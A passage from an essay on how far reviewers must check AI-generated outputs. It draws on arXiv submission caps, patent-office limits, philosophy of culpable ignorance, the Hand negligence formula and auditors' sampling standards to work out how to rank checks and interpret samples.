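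| Same growth, capacity doubled at the start | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Growth cut to 15 percent a year | 5.0 | 16.5 |

The office using half its capacity gains slightly more from doubling its staff than from halving the growth rate. Slowing growth is much better than adding staff only when overload is still far off. The reviewer with 400 items is already overloaded, so she needs fewer items or more colleagues now, whatever the growth rate.

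Growth of 30 percent is realistic for some kinds of submission. Naito reports that mathematics submissions to arXiv between January and August 2026 were 33.5 percent higher than in the same months of 2025. *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (72news.ru, 2026) cites an estimate by *Nature* of 25 percent growth in preprints across the most popular servers in 2026. These figures cover preprints, not patent applications, and nobody knows how long such growth will last. Reviewing capacity might also compound, and if it grew as fast as the load, the load would never overtake it. Naito considers that unrealistic for trained human reviewers, though whether capacity can keep up depends partly on how much of the checking AI tools can take over.

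### Limiting load without judging content

People can get around a limit on the number of submissions by putting more into each one. Naito therefore proposes a "cognitive cost score" that estimates how much work a submission will cause. It uses only features that a computer can count, such as the claims in a patent application, the pages of its description and the references it cites. He wants to avoid judging content at this stage because an AI system could make the same errors that review is meant to catch, and having people do it would use up the time he is trying to protect.

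Each count is divided by the median count in a fixed set of past submissions, which gives a ratio xᵢ. The score is

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

where each weight w reflects how much that feature adds to review time. Suppose that the median application has 15 claims, 40 pages and 20 references, and that all the weights are 1. An application with 30 claims, 80 pages and 40 references has twice the median of each and scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with 150 claims, 8 pages and 4 references scores 10, because a ratio below one counts as one. Without that floor, it would score 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and an applicant could make up for an enormous number of claims by keeping everything else short.

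The institution uses the score to route each submission and protects reviewers with a separate cap on their total review time. It sets the cap, for example at 100 hours a week, below the point where errors start to rise in its records. Reviewers take submissions in order and carry unfinished work over to the next week. Because the cap applies to hours worked, it holds even when a submission takes longer than the score indicated. The backlog can still grow, and if demand keeps compounding, the institution can keep it from growing without limit only by accepting an ever smaller share of submissions.

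Submissions with a high score, or beyond the sender's allowance, take a separate route into the queue. Naito sets four requirements for this route. Nobody on it judges content, and heavier use of it must not take up more of the reviewers' time. The sender must use the time of a person whose identity has been verified, rather than pay a fee, because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would exclude many others. Each submission must also require its own share of that person's time, so that nobody can clear a thousand at once.

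Naito describes a system in which people wait at an office that checks their identity when they arrive and when they leave, to show that an institution could meet all four requirements. With a base wait of two hours, a submission at eight times the score threshold would require sixteen hours. He does not recommend this system and hopes that someone will find a less burdensome one. The system would also do little to deter valuable submissions. If a submission is worth 10,000 to a sender who can pay someone 30 an hour to wait, then even at twice the threshold, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours before sending it stopped being worthwhile.

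Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has tested whether the score predicts review time. He ran a simulation with 100,000 sets of values drawn from mostly assumed ranges. In the median case, overload arrived in year 8 under the full proposal and in year 5 when the institution only added capacity. If applicants learned to evade the score within about six years, the proposal lost its advantage in most of the draws. They could easily do so, because AI tools are good at rewriting a text to fit a page limit. The limit on the number of submissions held up better than the score, provided that running it did not take resources from review. In the median case, more than 90 percent of demand exceeded capacity by year 20 under every strategy. These results follow from his assumptions and are not forecasts of when any real institution will be overloaded.

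### What happened when institutions set limits

arXiv has tried two kinds of limit. Its volunteer moderators screen papers and do not referee them, so it is an imperfect test of limits on full review. In October 2025, its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, unless they had already passed peer review. According to 404 Media, arXiv explained that generative AI had made papers fast and easy to write, especially those without new results. It presented the change as stricter enforcement of old rules. Ordinary research papers were unaffected, The Decoder adds, though arXiv said that it might extend the measure to other fields. This spared the moderators some work, but only by relying on the referees of journals and conferences, who are short of time themselves.

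Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two papers a month. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, and that AI tools have put that limit in doubt. She calls the new rule a stopgap. Monthly submissions grew by about 10 percent a year from September 2016 (9,869) to September 2024 (20,569), then by about 40 percent a year to September 2026 (40,363). The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support requests.

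Rejected papers count towards the limit, as The Insider (2026) reports, because moderators spend time on them too. A paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that large collaborations could therefore get around the limit by taking turns uploading.

Submissions to arXiv still rose in the limit's first month. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4 percent more than in September. One month is weak evidence, since the number might have been even higher without the limit. But the increase points to a problem with Naito's model, in which a binding limit stops submissions from growing. A limit of two per person does that only if the number of people submitting stays the same, and about 21,000 people submitting two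 papers each could reach the October total.

Patent offices have tried to limit the size of applications. In 2007, as Naito recounts, the United States Patent and Trademark Office adopted a rule that entitled applicants to no more than 25 claims, with at most five independent claims (those that do not build on another claim). Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office rescinded it in 2009. A limit can thus fail on legal grounds before anyone learns whether it improves review.

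Fees for large applications have lasted longer. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. After it introduced higher claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the protection just as broad. At offices that charge for claims but hardly for length, descriptions have grown longer for two decades. Applicants respond to whatever the office counts, which is a reason to combine several counts, as Naito does, but also to expect people to find ways around the combination.

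Courts have less freedom to limit volume, because people have a right to bring a case. They restrict the length of briefs, and some require people who have repeatedly brought abusive lawsuits to ask permission before filing again. A cap on the number of cases each person can bring would be much harder to justify. A lawyer can still decide how much AI-drafted material to use in her own filings, so the strict duty in *Ayinde* does not depend on courts being able to turn cases away.

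### What lower volume costs

Limiting submissions makes some people wait, but so does unlimited intake. IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, complained that a few authors were sending in many poor papers and delaying good ones by days or weeks. A limit per person shifts more of the delay to those who submit most. This seems fair when they are flooding the system, but less so when a productive researcher finishes three good papers in a month. For patents, where the filing date can decide who owns an invention, Naito would record the legal date as soon as an application arrives and delay only the decision. He would exempt urgent proceedings from the delay.

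Limits also affect people unequally. A limit per uploader restricts a scientist who works alone more than a collaboration of fifty, which has fifty possible uploaders. Waiting in an office is harder for people who are disabled, live far away or cannot afford to miss work, while a company can pay others to wait. Even a rule that looks neutral can shift work onto particular groups. Physics Today describes the record protest against arXiv's requirement that every submission include an English version. Moderators cannot judge papers in languages they do not read, but the requirement saves them time by giving more work to authors who write in other languages. Similarly, if Haringey Law Centre took fewer cases so that its staff could check every citation, some tenants might have no lawyer.

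These drawbacks should be weighed against what happens without a limit. Naito argues that overloaded institutions ration their attention anyway, by approving submissions in batches or trusting applicants with a good reputation. An explicit limit at least lets people see the rationing and contest it. He would adopt his full proposal only where the harm it prevents outweighs the burden on applicants and the cost of running it, and he does not claim that any particular field meets that condition.

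Deployers can easily overlook the benefits they give up, because nobody complains about an output that was never produced. Cutting the reviewer's queue from 400 items to 70 prevents about 6.6 errors a day but also loses about 323 correct items. William James made a related objection to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896), arguing that avoiding error is only one aim and that a person who pursues it above all else will miss many truths.

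Whether the deployer should accept that loss depends on the benefit of a correct item, B, and the net harm of an item with an error, H. At an error rate of 2 percent, an unchecked item has an expected value of 0.98B − 0.02H, which is positive as long as H is less than 49 times B. The harm from a wrong dose in a patient's record could easily exceed that, while the harm from most mistakes in a routine appointment reminder would not. Under the strict view, the deployer would hold back both the record and the reminder until someone had checked them.

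## Limits set by the stakes and by the difficulty of checking

When a deployer accepts more items than its reviewer can check, someone has to decide which ones she should review. It seems reasonable to check doses first and appointment times later. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) defends the principle behind this judgement, that the more morally serious an action is, the more a person has to do to find out whether it is permissible.

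He imagines three people who might wonder whether anyone is inside an abandoned house. Jack is counting the town's residents, and he has done enough if he knocks, puts his head inside and shouts a few times. Jill's job is to demolish the house, so she may have to look in every room, perhaps twice. Brandon is inviting his neighbours to a party, and it is reasonable for him never to have thought about the house. Even if all three have the same evidence, Jill has to search harder because she could kill anyone she overlooked.

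Guerrero uses the word "blocker" for any fact that would make an action wrong. A person asleep upstairs is a blocker for demolishing the house, but not for inviting the neighbours to a party. He holds that it is generally unreasonable to act without looking for the obvious blockers. For a reviewer, a wrong dose is an obvious blocker for approving a patient's record.

This principle offers another answer to the question Clifford left open, whether a low error rate is enough evidence to approve an item unread. Suppose that Jill only shouts from the doorway and hears nothing. Guerrero says we could describe her in two ways. Either she has enough evidence to believe the house is empty but not enough to demolish it, or the stakes are so high that she doesn't have enough evidence even to believe it. He thinks it matters little which description we choose. On the first description, a reviewer who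 knows that 98 percent of items are correct may believe that any given item is correct and may approve an appointment reminder on that basis, but she would need stronger evidence to approve a dose.

### Acting while in doubt

Sometimes a person inquires properly and still does not find the answer. Guerrero's example is Douglas, who wonders whether pigs have a moral status that would make it wrong to kill them for food. He makes a reasonable effort to decide but can't. He has other food he would enjoy, but he kills a pig and eats it because he likes the taste. Guerrero considers Douglas blameless for his ignorance but blameworthy for the killing, because he knew it might be gravely wrong and had no weighty moral reason to take the risk.

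This is a counterexample to Rosen's principle that someone who acts from ignorance is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for the ignorance. It also shows that a reviewer can do all the checking anyone could ask of her and still be wrong to approve an item. If she searches the patient's record for a dose and cannot confirm it, she should hold the item back or ask someone who knows.

Taken literally, the principle would forbid a great deal, because people rarely know for certain that they are doing no harm. Guerrero considers limiting it to people who are less than, say, 80 percent confident. But a fixed figure would not work for review, because a reviewer who is 98 percent confident about every item could approve every dose unread. The confidence she needs has to rise with the harm an error would do.

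One way to do this is to multiply the harm by its probability. If Douglas thinks there is a 50 percent chance that killing the pig does 100 points of moral harm, he needs a reason worth more than 50 points. Guerrero finds this version theoretically interesting but hard to apply, because people seldom have such precise figures. A reviewer whose deployer records past errors can estimate the probability better than Douglas can, but she may still have to guess at the harm.

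### What a person may weigh against the stakes

A principle about stakes also has to specify which reasons excuse a person from inquiring. Hartford accepts that more important duties can override the duty to know. A doctor treating patients in an epidemic, for example, may let her medical journals pile up unread. But if only something morally more important can excuse a person from inquiring, she will rarely be excused, because little of what people do in an ordinary day is more important than finding out whether they are harming others.

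Bradford, in "Hard to Know" (2017), is more generous. As Hartford describes her view, blame is reduced when finding out would mean giving up other goods, including "the good of living as the author of one's life". Bradford follows Guerrero in requiring more effort when more is at stake, so someone may put her own projects first when the possible wrong is small. According to Pongiglione, Bradford holds that when the possible wrong is very serious, ignorance is blameworthy almost regardless of how much effort finding out would take.

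On this view, a reviewer who goes home on time has a good excuse for leaving appointment reminders unchecked, but a much weaker one for leaving 330 dosing instructions unchecked. Hartford similarly argues that Bob, the factory owner, cannot excuse his failure to investigate his toxic waste by saying that he was living as the author of his own life. Bradford's proposal makes the duty less demanding when little is at stake, but it does little to reduce the duty of a reviewer whose whole queue is dangerous.

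### The Hand formula

American negligence law has a similar test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it guards against. Its best-known statement is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals court decision about a barge that sank in New York Harbor.

The barge, the *Anna C*, was carrying flour and lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. On 4 January 1944, two men from a tug readjusted the lines that held the barges to the pier. The lines gave way, the barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C* near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, the employee who looked after her, had left 21 hours before the accident. The court had to decide whether his absence was negligence by the barge's owner, which would reduce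 the damages the owner could recover.

Judge Learned Hand reviewed earlier cases about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He explained that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L.

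The owner must do more in a storm or a crowded harbour, where the danger is greater. Hand added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", since even a man who lives aboard has to go ashore at times. The court held only that, with barges constantly moving in and out during the war, the company should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse for being away.

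The Second Circuit also asked which part of the harm the bargee could have prevented. It saw no reason to think that the two men would have listened if he had objected to how they tied the lines. The company could therefore recover in full for the collision damage. But he could have found the leak and called for help, so the company had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Because a precaution counts only to the extent that it would have worked, the formula for a reviewer must include the detection rate as well as the probability of an error.

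### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an item contains an error, d the detection rate, H the harm that an error will do if it gets through, and c the cost of a full check. Without a check, the expected harm is pH. With a check, an error gets through only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected harm falls to p(1 − d)H. The check therefore averts pH − p(1 − d)H, or pdH, and is worth making if

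p × d × H > c.

This assumes that correcting an error takes no extra time and that reviewers do not introduce new errors. If harm is measured in minutes of the reviewer's time, a six-minute check is worthwhile when 0.02 × 0.8 × H > 6, using the example's error rate and detection rate. The reviewer should therefore check an item if an error in it would do harm equivalent to more than 375 minutes of her time, which is also the average time she needs to find one error.

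The threshold rises as AI systems improve. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, it is 1,500 units, so the reviewer could reasonably skip many items she had to check before. It also rises when errors are harder to find. If a six-minute check catches only 40 percent of them, the threshold is 750 units.

The formula requires a common unit for a patient's injury and a reviewer's time, and people can dispute any choice of unit. Someone who values the injury at 400 units will require a check, while someone who values it at 300 will not. But a deployer with only one reviewer for 400 items has already made such a choice, even if nobody wrote it down. Stating the numbers at least lets patients and reviewers object to them.

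A more serious problem is that the rule applies to one check at a time. If an error in any of the 400 items would do 10,000 units of harm, each check averts 160 units on average and costs 6. Under the rule, the reviewer should therefore make all 400 checks, which takes 40 hours, so the formula does not resolve Hartford's dilemma.

Bradford's point about other goods helps a little here. The burden of a minute's checking can vary, because losing an hour of her evening or sleep is worse for the reviewer than losing an hour of her working day. In this case, however, checking remains worthwhile until the burden of a minute reaches about 27 units. Hand's remark about the prison suggests a firmer limit, since it implies that the bargee may go ashore even if staying would prevent some expected harm. The duty in that case also belonged to the company, which could have paid a second man to stay aboard.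 If, by the formula, far more checks are worth making than one person can make, the deployer has a reason to hire more reviewers.

### Which items to check first

When a reviewer has 420 minutes in a day, the main drawback of checking one item is that it leaves less time to check others. She should therefore rank items by the expected harm a check would prevent per minute, which is pdH divided by the length of the check in minutes. The table applies this to four hypothetical errors, each with a probability of 2 percent.

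| Possible error | Harm | Minutes per check | Detection rate | Harm averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose in a record | 10,000 | 6 | 80% | 26.7 |
| Wrong patient's name on a referral | 1,000 | 2 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Serious symptom left out of a summary | 10,000 | 60 | 10% | 0.33 |
| Wrong time in an appointment reminder | 100 | 6 | 80% | 0.27 |

The missing symptom is as dangerous as the wrong dose, but it ranks almost as low as the reminder because the reviewer would probably not find it even after an hour. She is right to spend that hour on doses, but doing so does not make the summary safe. If the deployer kept a searchable recording of each consultation, so that a ten-minute check found 60 percent of such omissions, the figure for the missing symptom would rise from 0.33 to 12 units per minute.

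Now suppose the reviewer's 400 items are 40 dosing instructions, in which an error would do 10,000 units of harm, and 360 routine letters, in which an error would do 100. The error rate, detection rate and length of a check are the same for both. The expected harm is 8,000 units from the instructions and 720 from the letters, or 8,720 in total.

Checking the 40 instructions takes 240 minutes and averts 6,400 units, about 73 percent of the total. Checking 70 items at random would take three hours longer and avert only 14 percent. Ranking improves the result because the errors she finds are the ones that matter most, though she finds no more errors per check.

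She has 180 minutes left, enough for 30 more checks. Spending them on letters would avert 48 units of harm and bring the total to about 74 percent. By the threshold rule, this is not worth her time, because an error in a letter would do less than 375 units of harm. Checking 30 of the instructions a second time would be far more useful. After the first check, 0.4 percent of them still contain an error on average, so a second check that also caught 80 percent of errors would avert 32 units per instruction, compared with 1.6 per letter. The total would rise to about 84 percent. The same reasoning justifies Jill's second search of the house. However, a reviewer may well miss the same error twice, so it would be better for a colleague to make the second check.

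### Stakes that nobody can see in advance

This ranking depends on knowing which items are dangerous, and Hartford objects that people often learn what is at stake only by inquiring. Samuel, for example, does not know that buying potatoes supports forced labour, so he cannot judge whether his other interests outweigh his duty to find out. The strength of that duty depends on what he would discover.

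Reviewers who use the deployer's labels to decide which letters to check may miss some high-stakes ones. A letter labelled as billing may mention a change of dose in its last paragraph. An AI system can also raise the stakes by mistake, for example if it adds a line to an appointment reminder telling the patient to stop taking a medicine. AI-generated risk scores could replace the labels, but someone would have to find out how often the scores were wrong.

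Hartford thinks that Guerrero's principle works best for people who know that they are ignorant of something important, but Guerrero applies it more widely. Rosen had argued that an ancient Hittite lord who kept slaves was blameless because it would have taken a "moral genius" to see that slavery was wrong. Guerrero replies that confining and beating people is so serious that the lord was obliged to ask whether it was permissible, and that this obligation does not seem to depend on whether he realised how serious it was.

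The duty to investigate still has limits. Guerrero imagines Clint, whose kitchen light has two switches. Through a completely obscure chain of causes, turning on the light with the eastern switch gives two people in New York City heart attacks. Clint has no duty to investigate his switches, because nothing about them suggests that they could hurt anyone.

A mislabelled letter falls somewhere between these cases. If the deployer knows that billing letters sometimes include dosing changes, it has no good excuse for labelling them all as routine. If no one has ever found such a letter, the reviewer who trusts the label is more like Clint. This distinction helps to decide whom to blame afterwards, but it does not help the reviewer decide how to spend her time, because she cannot give an item extra attention when she has no sign of the danger.

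One reply to Hartford is that the reviewer should keep some time for items that seem unimportant. She could check all 40 dosing instructions and spend her remaining 30 checks on letters chosen at random. She would then have a 30 in 360 chance, or about 8 percent, of opening a given mislabelled letter. Since she misses a fifth of the errors in the items she checks, she would have less than a 7 percent chance of catching an error in that letter, compared with 80 percent if the label had been right.

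That is poor protection for the patient who receives the letter. Random checks are more useful for discovering that the labels are unreliable. If 10 of the 360 "routine" letters are really dosing instructions, the reviewer has about a 59 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. Ten mislabelled letters are also enough to make random checks worth doing, because the average harm from an error in a "routine" letter then reaches the threshold of 375 units.

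She could also use the 180 minutes to look for high stakes instead of errors. That would give her 30 seconds for each of the 360 letters, which may be enough to notice that one mentions a medicine. She could then check that letter fully, but she would have to skip twelve others. This works only if the danger is visible at a glance, which is more likely in a five-line reminder than on the third page of a long letter. Still, the approach weakens Hartford's objection as it applies to reviewers. Samuel would have to investigate everything in his basket to find the harmful purchase, whereas a reviewer can often see what kind of harm an item could do long before she knows whether it contains an error.

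### Four things that make the truth hard to find

Philosophers disagree about whether difficulty excuses ignorance. According to Pongiglione, Bradford holds that difficulty alone does not. Something is difficult if it takes a lot of effort, and a lazy person may find an inquiry as hard as someone with a mental disability does, but only the person with the disability has an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describe Björnsson's contrary view, that a slaveholder in the ancient world was less blameworthy than a modern one because her society made it harder for her to show proper moral concern.

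Pongiglione replies to Bradford that duties to know can differ between people and between topics. Her account considers the quality of the available information first, and then the person's effort. If the information on something is bad enough, a person may be blameless for not knowing it, however conscientious she is. Four factors affect the quality of information. Pongiglione was writing about citizens and consumers, but all four also apply to AI outputs.

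The difficulty of checking depends partly on how much false information accompanies the true. Pongiglione cites surveys in which Italians put unemployment among immigrants at over 40 percent, when the real figure was a little under 15 percent. She thinks such mistakes are unsurprising when politicians and partisan newspapers spread alarming stories. In a fluent AI-written summary of a patient's record, a false sentence can be as clear and confidently worded as the true ones, so a reviewer cannot rely on style to spot it, but she can still compare the summary with the record. If an AI system reports a sign of heart disease in a scan and a clinician sees nothing unusual in the image, she has less to go on, because a false report would look the same to her as a true one.

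Access to experts also affects how hard a claim is to check. A parent who hears that vaccines cause autism can ask a paediatrician, but a shopper who wants to know how workers were treated at a phone factory may not even know whom to ask. The reviewer of a consultation summary can usually ask the doctor who saw the patient. The clinician with the scan can ask a more experienced colleague, but the colleague may see nothing either, and the clinician may then need a different kind of test, which takes time and could carry its own risks.

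People must also be able to tell which sources are reliable. Pongiglione doubts that a layperson could tell a sound investigative report on a firm's factories from a magazine article that describes them more favourably. A reviewer can look up the sources that an AI-written text names, but she has no obvious way to begin checking a claim without a source. For the scan, the best evidence would be a record of how often the system's reports about similar patients proved correct. A hospital or the system's supplier could compile such a record much more easily than one clinician.

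The last factor is how widely the people around a reviewer know about the problem. If nobody on a hospital ward has mentioned a kind of error typical of the ward's AI system, a new reviewer who misses that error has a better excuse than a lawyer who misses an invented case. The deployer can easily remove that excuse by telling each reviewer what the others have found.

Pongiglione holds that ignorance is always culpable when information is good in all four respects, because finding out takes so little effort. A person can be blameless when the information is poor in all of them. Most topics fall in between, and whether someone is to blame then depends on how hard they tried to find out.

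The finding in the scan is close to the bottom of this range, so the clinician can hardly be blamed for not knowing whether it is correct. But like Douglas, she is aware that she doesn't know. If the finding would lead to dangerous surgery, she should try to confirm it with another test before relying on it. If the patient could die during the delay, she may have a strong enough reason to act without confirmation. Ignoring the finding could also harm the patient, so a rule to disregard whatever she cannot verify would not be safe either.

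Pongiglione's account is less helpful when the problem is the number of items. Suppose that all 400 AI-written records are easy to compare with their sources, that experienced colleagues are nearby and that everyone on the ward knows what errors to expect. Then the information about each item is excellent, and the reviewer has no excuse for any error she misses, even though comparing all 400 takes 40 hours. Judging the quality of information topic by topic excuses a citizen from knowing some facts, but it doesn't excuse this reviewer from checking any of the records.

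### How much effort is enough

Pongiglione says that when the information on a topic is imperfect, "maximum effort" is enough to escape blame. By this she means the most a person can put into the search at that moment in her life, given her limited time and expertise, so someone who works two jobs and has never done research owes less effort than a retired scientist.

Pongiglione also writes that ignorance is blameless only when people try to the best of their ability, which makes maximum effort a requirement and not just one way to escape blame. A reviewer who could have stayed until midnight but left earlier would then be to blame for errors she might have found that evening, so the duty would again be overdemanding.

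The allowance for limited time avoids this result only if some of a person's time does not count as available. If the reviewer's evenings don't count, she can do at most 70 full checks a day. But then her duty shrinks whenever the deployer gives her less time, and a reviewer given ten minutes for 400 items would satisfy it by checking one. The deployer would be to blame for that, though the reviewer might well not be.

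It is also unclear whether the standard applies to each item or to the whole day. If it applies to each item, checking the first record as thoroughly as she can might take seven hours and leave the other 399 unchecked. If it applies to the whole day, she has to divide her effort among the records, and she needs to consider the stakes because the quality of information isn't enough to decide how. For example, an hour of careful work on appointment reminders would not excuse neglecting the dosing instructions.

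Pongiglione suggests a milder standard when she discusses climate change, where sound information and misinformation are both plentiful. A responsible inquirer gathers evidence, consults several sources, reflects critically on her beliefs and is willing to change them. These requirements concern how well she inquires, and she can meet them without giving up all her free time. By this standard, a reviewer has inquired responsibly if she makes careful six-minute checks during her working day, starts with the most dangerous items and reports what she did not reach, even if she could have checked ten more items that evening.

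## Checking a sample under a stated procedure

Financial auditors have long had to check responsibly in limited time, and their profession has written rules for this. A company's auditor gives an opinion on whether its financial statements present its finances fairly. A large company may record millions of transactions a year, so the auditor examines only some of them. A deployer could limit the duty to check AI outputs in the same way, by publishing a sound procedure for checking a sample. A reviewer who followed the procedure would have done her duty even if an error got through.

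### What an auditor promises

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies. *AS 1000*, its standard on their general responsibilities, requires them to obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements contain no material misstatement. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. A misstatement is material if people who rely on the statements might reasonably decide differently because of it. Several small misstatements can be material together.

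Under an older PCAOB standard, *AS 1015*, a material misstatement discovered after the audit did not by itself show that the auditor had been careless, because an auditor "is not an insurer". The standard quoted a legal treatise, *Cooley on Torts*, which said that a skilled worker promises good faith and integrity but not "infallibility".

The PCAOB (2024) has since replaced that standard and several others with *AS 1000*, which does not repeat the sentence about later discoveries. The audit industry's Center for Audit Quality, CAQ (2023), had reported widespread concern among firms that the proposed version would expand their responsibilities. Reasonable assurance is still less than absolute, so a missed misstatement should still not be proof of fault, but auditors no longer have an explicit rule to that effect.

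The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many other countries use, is more explicit. Its *Proposed ISA for LCE (Revised)* (2026), a draft standard for audits of simpler organisations, accepts that even a properly performed audit may miss some material misstatements, especially when someone has forged documents to hide a fraud. It adds that this does not justify settling for less than persuasive evidence. By the same reasoning, a reviewer could miss an error without being at fault, but the fact that some errors always get through would not excuse skimming.

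### How auditors draw conclusions from a sample

The PCAOB's *AS 2315* justifies sampling by comparing the cost and time of examining everything with the consequences of a wrong conclusion. If that comparison does not justify accepting some uncertainty, the auditor has to examine everything. Judge Hand similarly compared the burden of a precaution with the expected harm.

An auditor first sets the tolerable misstatement, which is the largest misstatement an account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. She ranks items by stakes, examining every one that would be too risky to leave to sampling, such as a single payment larger than the tolerable misstatement. She then samples the rest, and each remaining item must have a chance of selection.

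The auditor then projects the errors she finds onto the items she did not examine. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50 items. She can estimate the total overstatement at $60,000. If that estimate is close to the tolerable misstatement, she may conclude that the risk of the actual misstatement exceeding the tolerable amount is too high.

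Auditors also use samples to test whether employees follow a rule, such as one requiring a manager to approve each payment. Suppose an auditor will tolerate missing approvals for up to 5 percent of payments. According to the PCAOB, she may be satisfied if she finds none in a sample of 60, but two or more may be too many. If 5 percent of payments lacked approval, the chance of finding none in 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent.

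An auditor who gets a bad result must do more than correct the errors in the sample. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) has adopted the international rules on this in *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011). The auditor may enlarge the sample, test something else, or ask the company's managers to investigate and make corrections. If many of the errors come from the same branch or month, she may decide to check everything from it. She may dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after further work has made her highly certain that it does not affect the rest. If she cannot test a selected item as planned or in another suitable way, she must count it as an error. Under the PCAOB rules, an auditor who still lacks sufficient evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

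### What 70 items can show

When the reviewer checks 70 of her 400 items at random, she has a 14 percent chance of finding any given error (coverage of 17.5 percent times a detection rate of 80 percent). If the queue contains eight errors, she has about a 30 percent chance (0.86⁸) of finding none of them, and so about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one.

If she finds none, she can calculate how high the error rate might still be. Let p be the error rate, d the detection rate and n the number of items checked. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a result with no errors would have only a 5 percent probability:

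(1 − pd)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/(nd). The table gives the bound for different numbers of checks, assuming a detection rate of 80 percent and no errors found.

| Checks without finding an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Working days at 70 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.9% | 0.4 |
| 70 | 5.2% | 1 |
| 150 | 2.5% | 2.1 |
| 375 | 1.0% | 5.4 |
| 37,500 | 0.01% | 536 |

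After 70 checks without an error, the reviewer can say only that the error rate is probably below about 5 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes about 375 checks, or 37.5 hours. She can spread them over more than a week's output only if the AI system's error rate is steady. If she cares only about one day's 400 items, about 225 checks are enough to rule out more than four errors, because they cover over half the batch. The PCAOB notes that for larger populations, population size has virtually no effect on the sample size an auditor needs.

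At the actual error rate of 2 percent, the reviewer would almost certainly find errors in 375 checks, about six on average, and would learn that the system does not meet a 1 percent standard. But good systems can also fail when the standard requires a perfect sample. If only one item in 1,000 contained an error, she would still find at least one error in 375 checks about a quarter of the time.

All these figures depend on the reviewer's detection rate. In its example of 60 payments, the PCAOB in effect assumes that the auditor recognises every violation, and it thinks that planning and supervision can make the risk of overlooking one negligible. A reviewer who finds 80 percent of errors needs to check about 75 items for the same assurance. If she finds only 40 percent, the bound after 70 checks doubles to 10.5 percent. The deployer therefore has to measure the reviewer's detection rate, for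 example by planting test errors, before anyone can interpret her results.

An auditor can often make do with a smaller sample because she has other evidence. The PCAOB offers a simple model, in which the overall risk of missing a material misstatement is a product of four risks:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD.

Here IR is the risk that the misstatement arises, CR the risk that the company's own controls miss it, AP the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it, and TD the risk that the sample misses it. An auditor who wants an overall risk of 5 percent, assumes that IR is 1, and puts CR at 50 percent and AP at 30 percent can accept a 33 percent risk for the sample. With a tolerable error rate of 5 percent, a reviewer who accepted the same sample risk would need only 27 checks without an error, compared with 74 if the sample were the only safeguard. The PCAOB warns that the model leaves out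 some factors. The model could mislead a deployer whose safeguards all tend to miss the same errors.

### Why most errors remain

Checking a sample mainly measures the process that produced the items, and removes few of the errors in the batch. When the reviewer corrects the 1.12 errors she finds on an average day, the error rate of the released items falls only from 2 percent to 1.72 percent. Likewise, the auditor who corrects $3,000 of overstatements leaves an estimated $57,000 of them in the accounts.

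The sample is more valuable if someone acts on what it shows. If the reviewer's findings lead the deployer to repair a faulty template and the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, the system makes six fewer errors a day, which is more than five times the number she catches.

The procedure therefore needs a rule for what happens after a bad result. The simplest rule is to check all 400 items whenever she finds an error. But she finds at least one on about 70 percent of days, and checking the other 330 items would take 33 hours each time, so this rule requires nearly as much work as checking everything. Under a rule modelled on the PCAOB's example, she would respond only when she found two or more errors. That would happen on about 30 percent of days at the usual error rate, and on 98 percent of days if the rate jumped to 10 percent. But if the rate rose only to 5 percent, she would fail to respond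 on more than a fifth of days.

Factory inspectors face the same choice when they sample a batch of goods. They set the number of defects they will accept in the sample, and if they find more, they may reject the batch or have someone inspect every item. They are judging the batch as a whole, so an inspector who applied the plan correctly is not at fault if a batch that passed contains a defective part. A reviewer can work this way only if she has the authority to hold a batch back.

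A limit on the error rate can also allow many more errors as the volume grows. With 40,000 items a day, a random sample of 70 gives almost the same upper bound of 5 percent. If 2 percent of the items are wrong, there are 800 errors a day, and the reviewer would still find about one. If every error harms somebody, the deployer should limit the expected number of errors as well as their rate.

### Sampling AI outputs in government

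Some official guidance on AI now includes sampling. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on the use of AI in public services. One of them, a British framework for testing AI, gives an example standard in which reviewers must find more than 80 percent of sampled outputs acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to set suitable measures and probabilistic thresholds before testing, but leaves many of the choices to them. Yorke studied what the documents require, not how often public bodies draw such samples or what they do when one fails.

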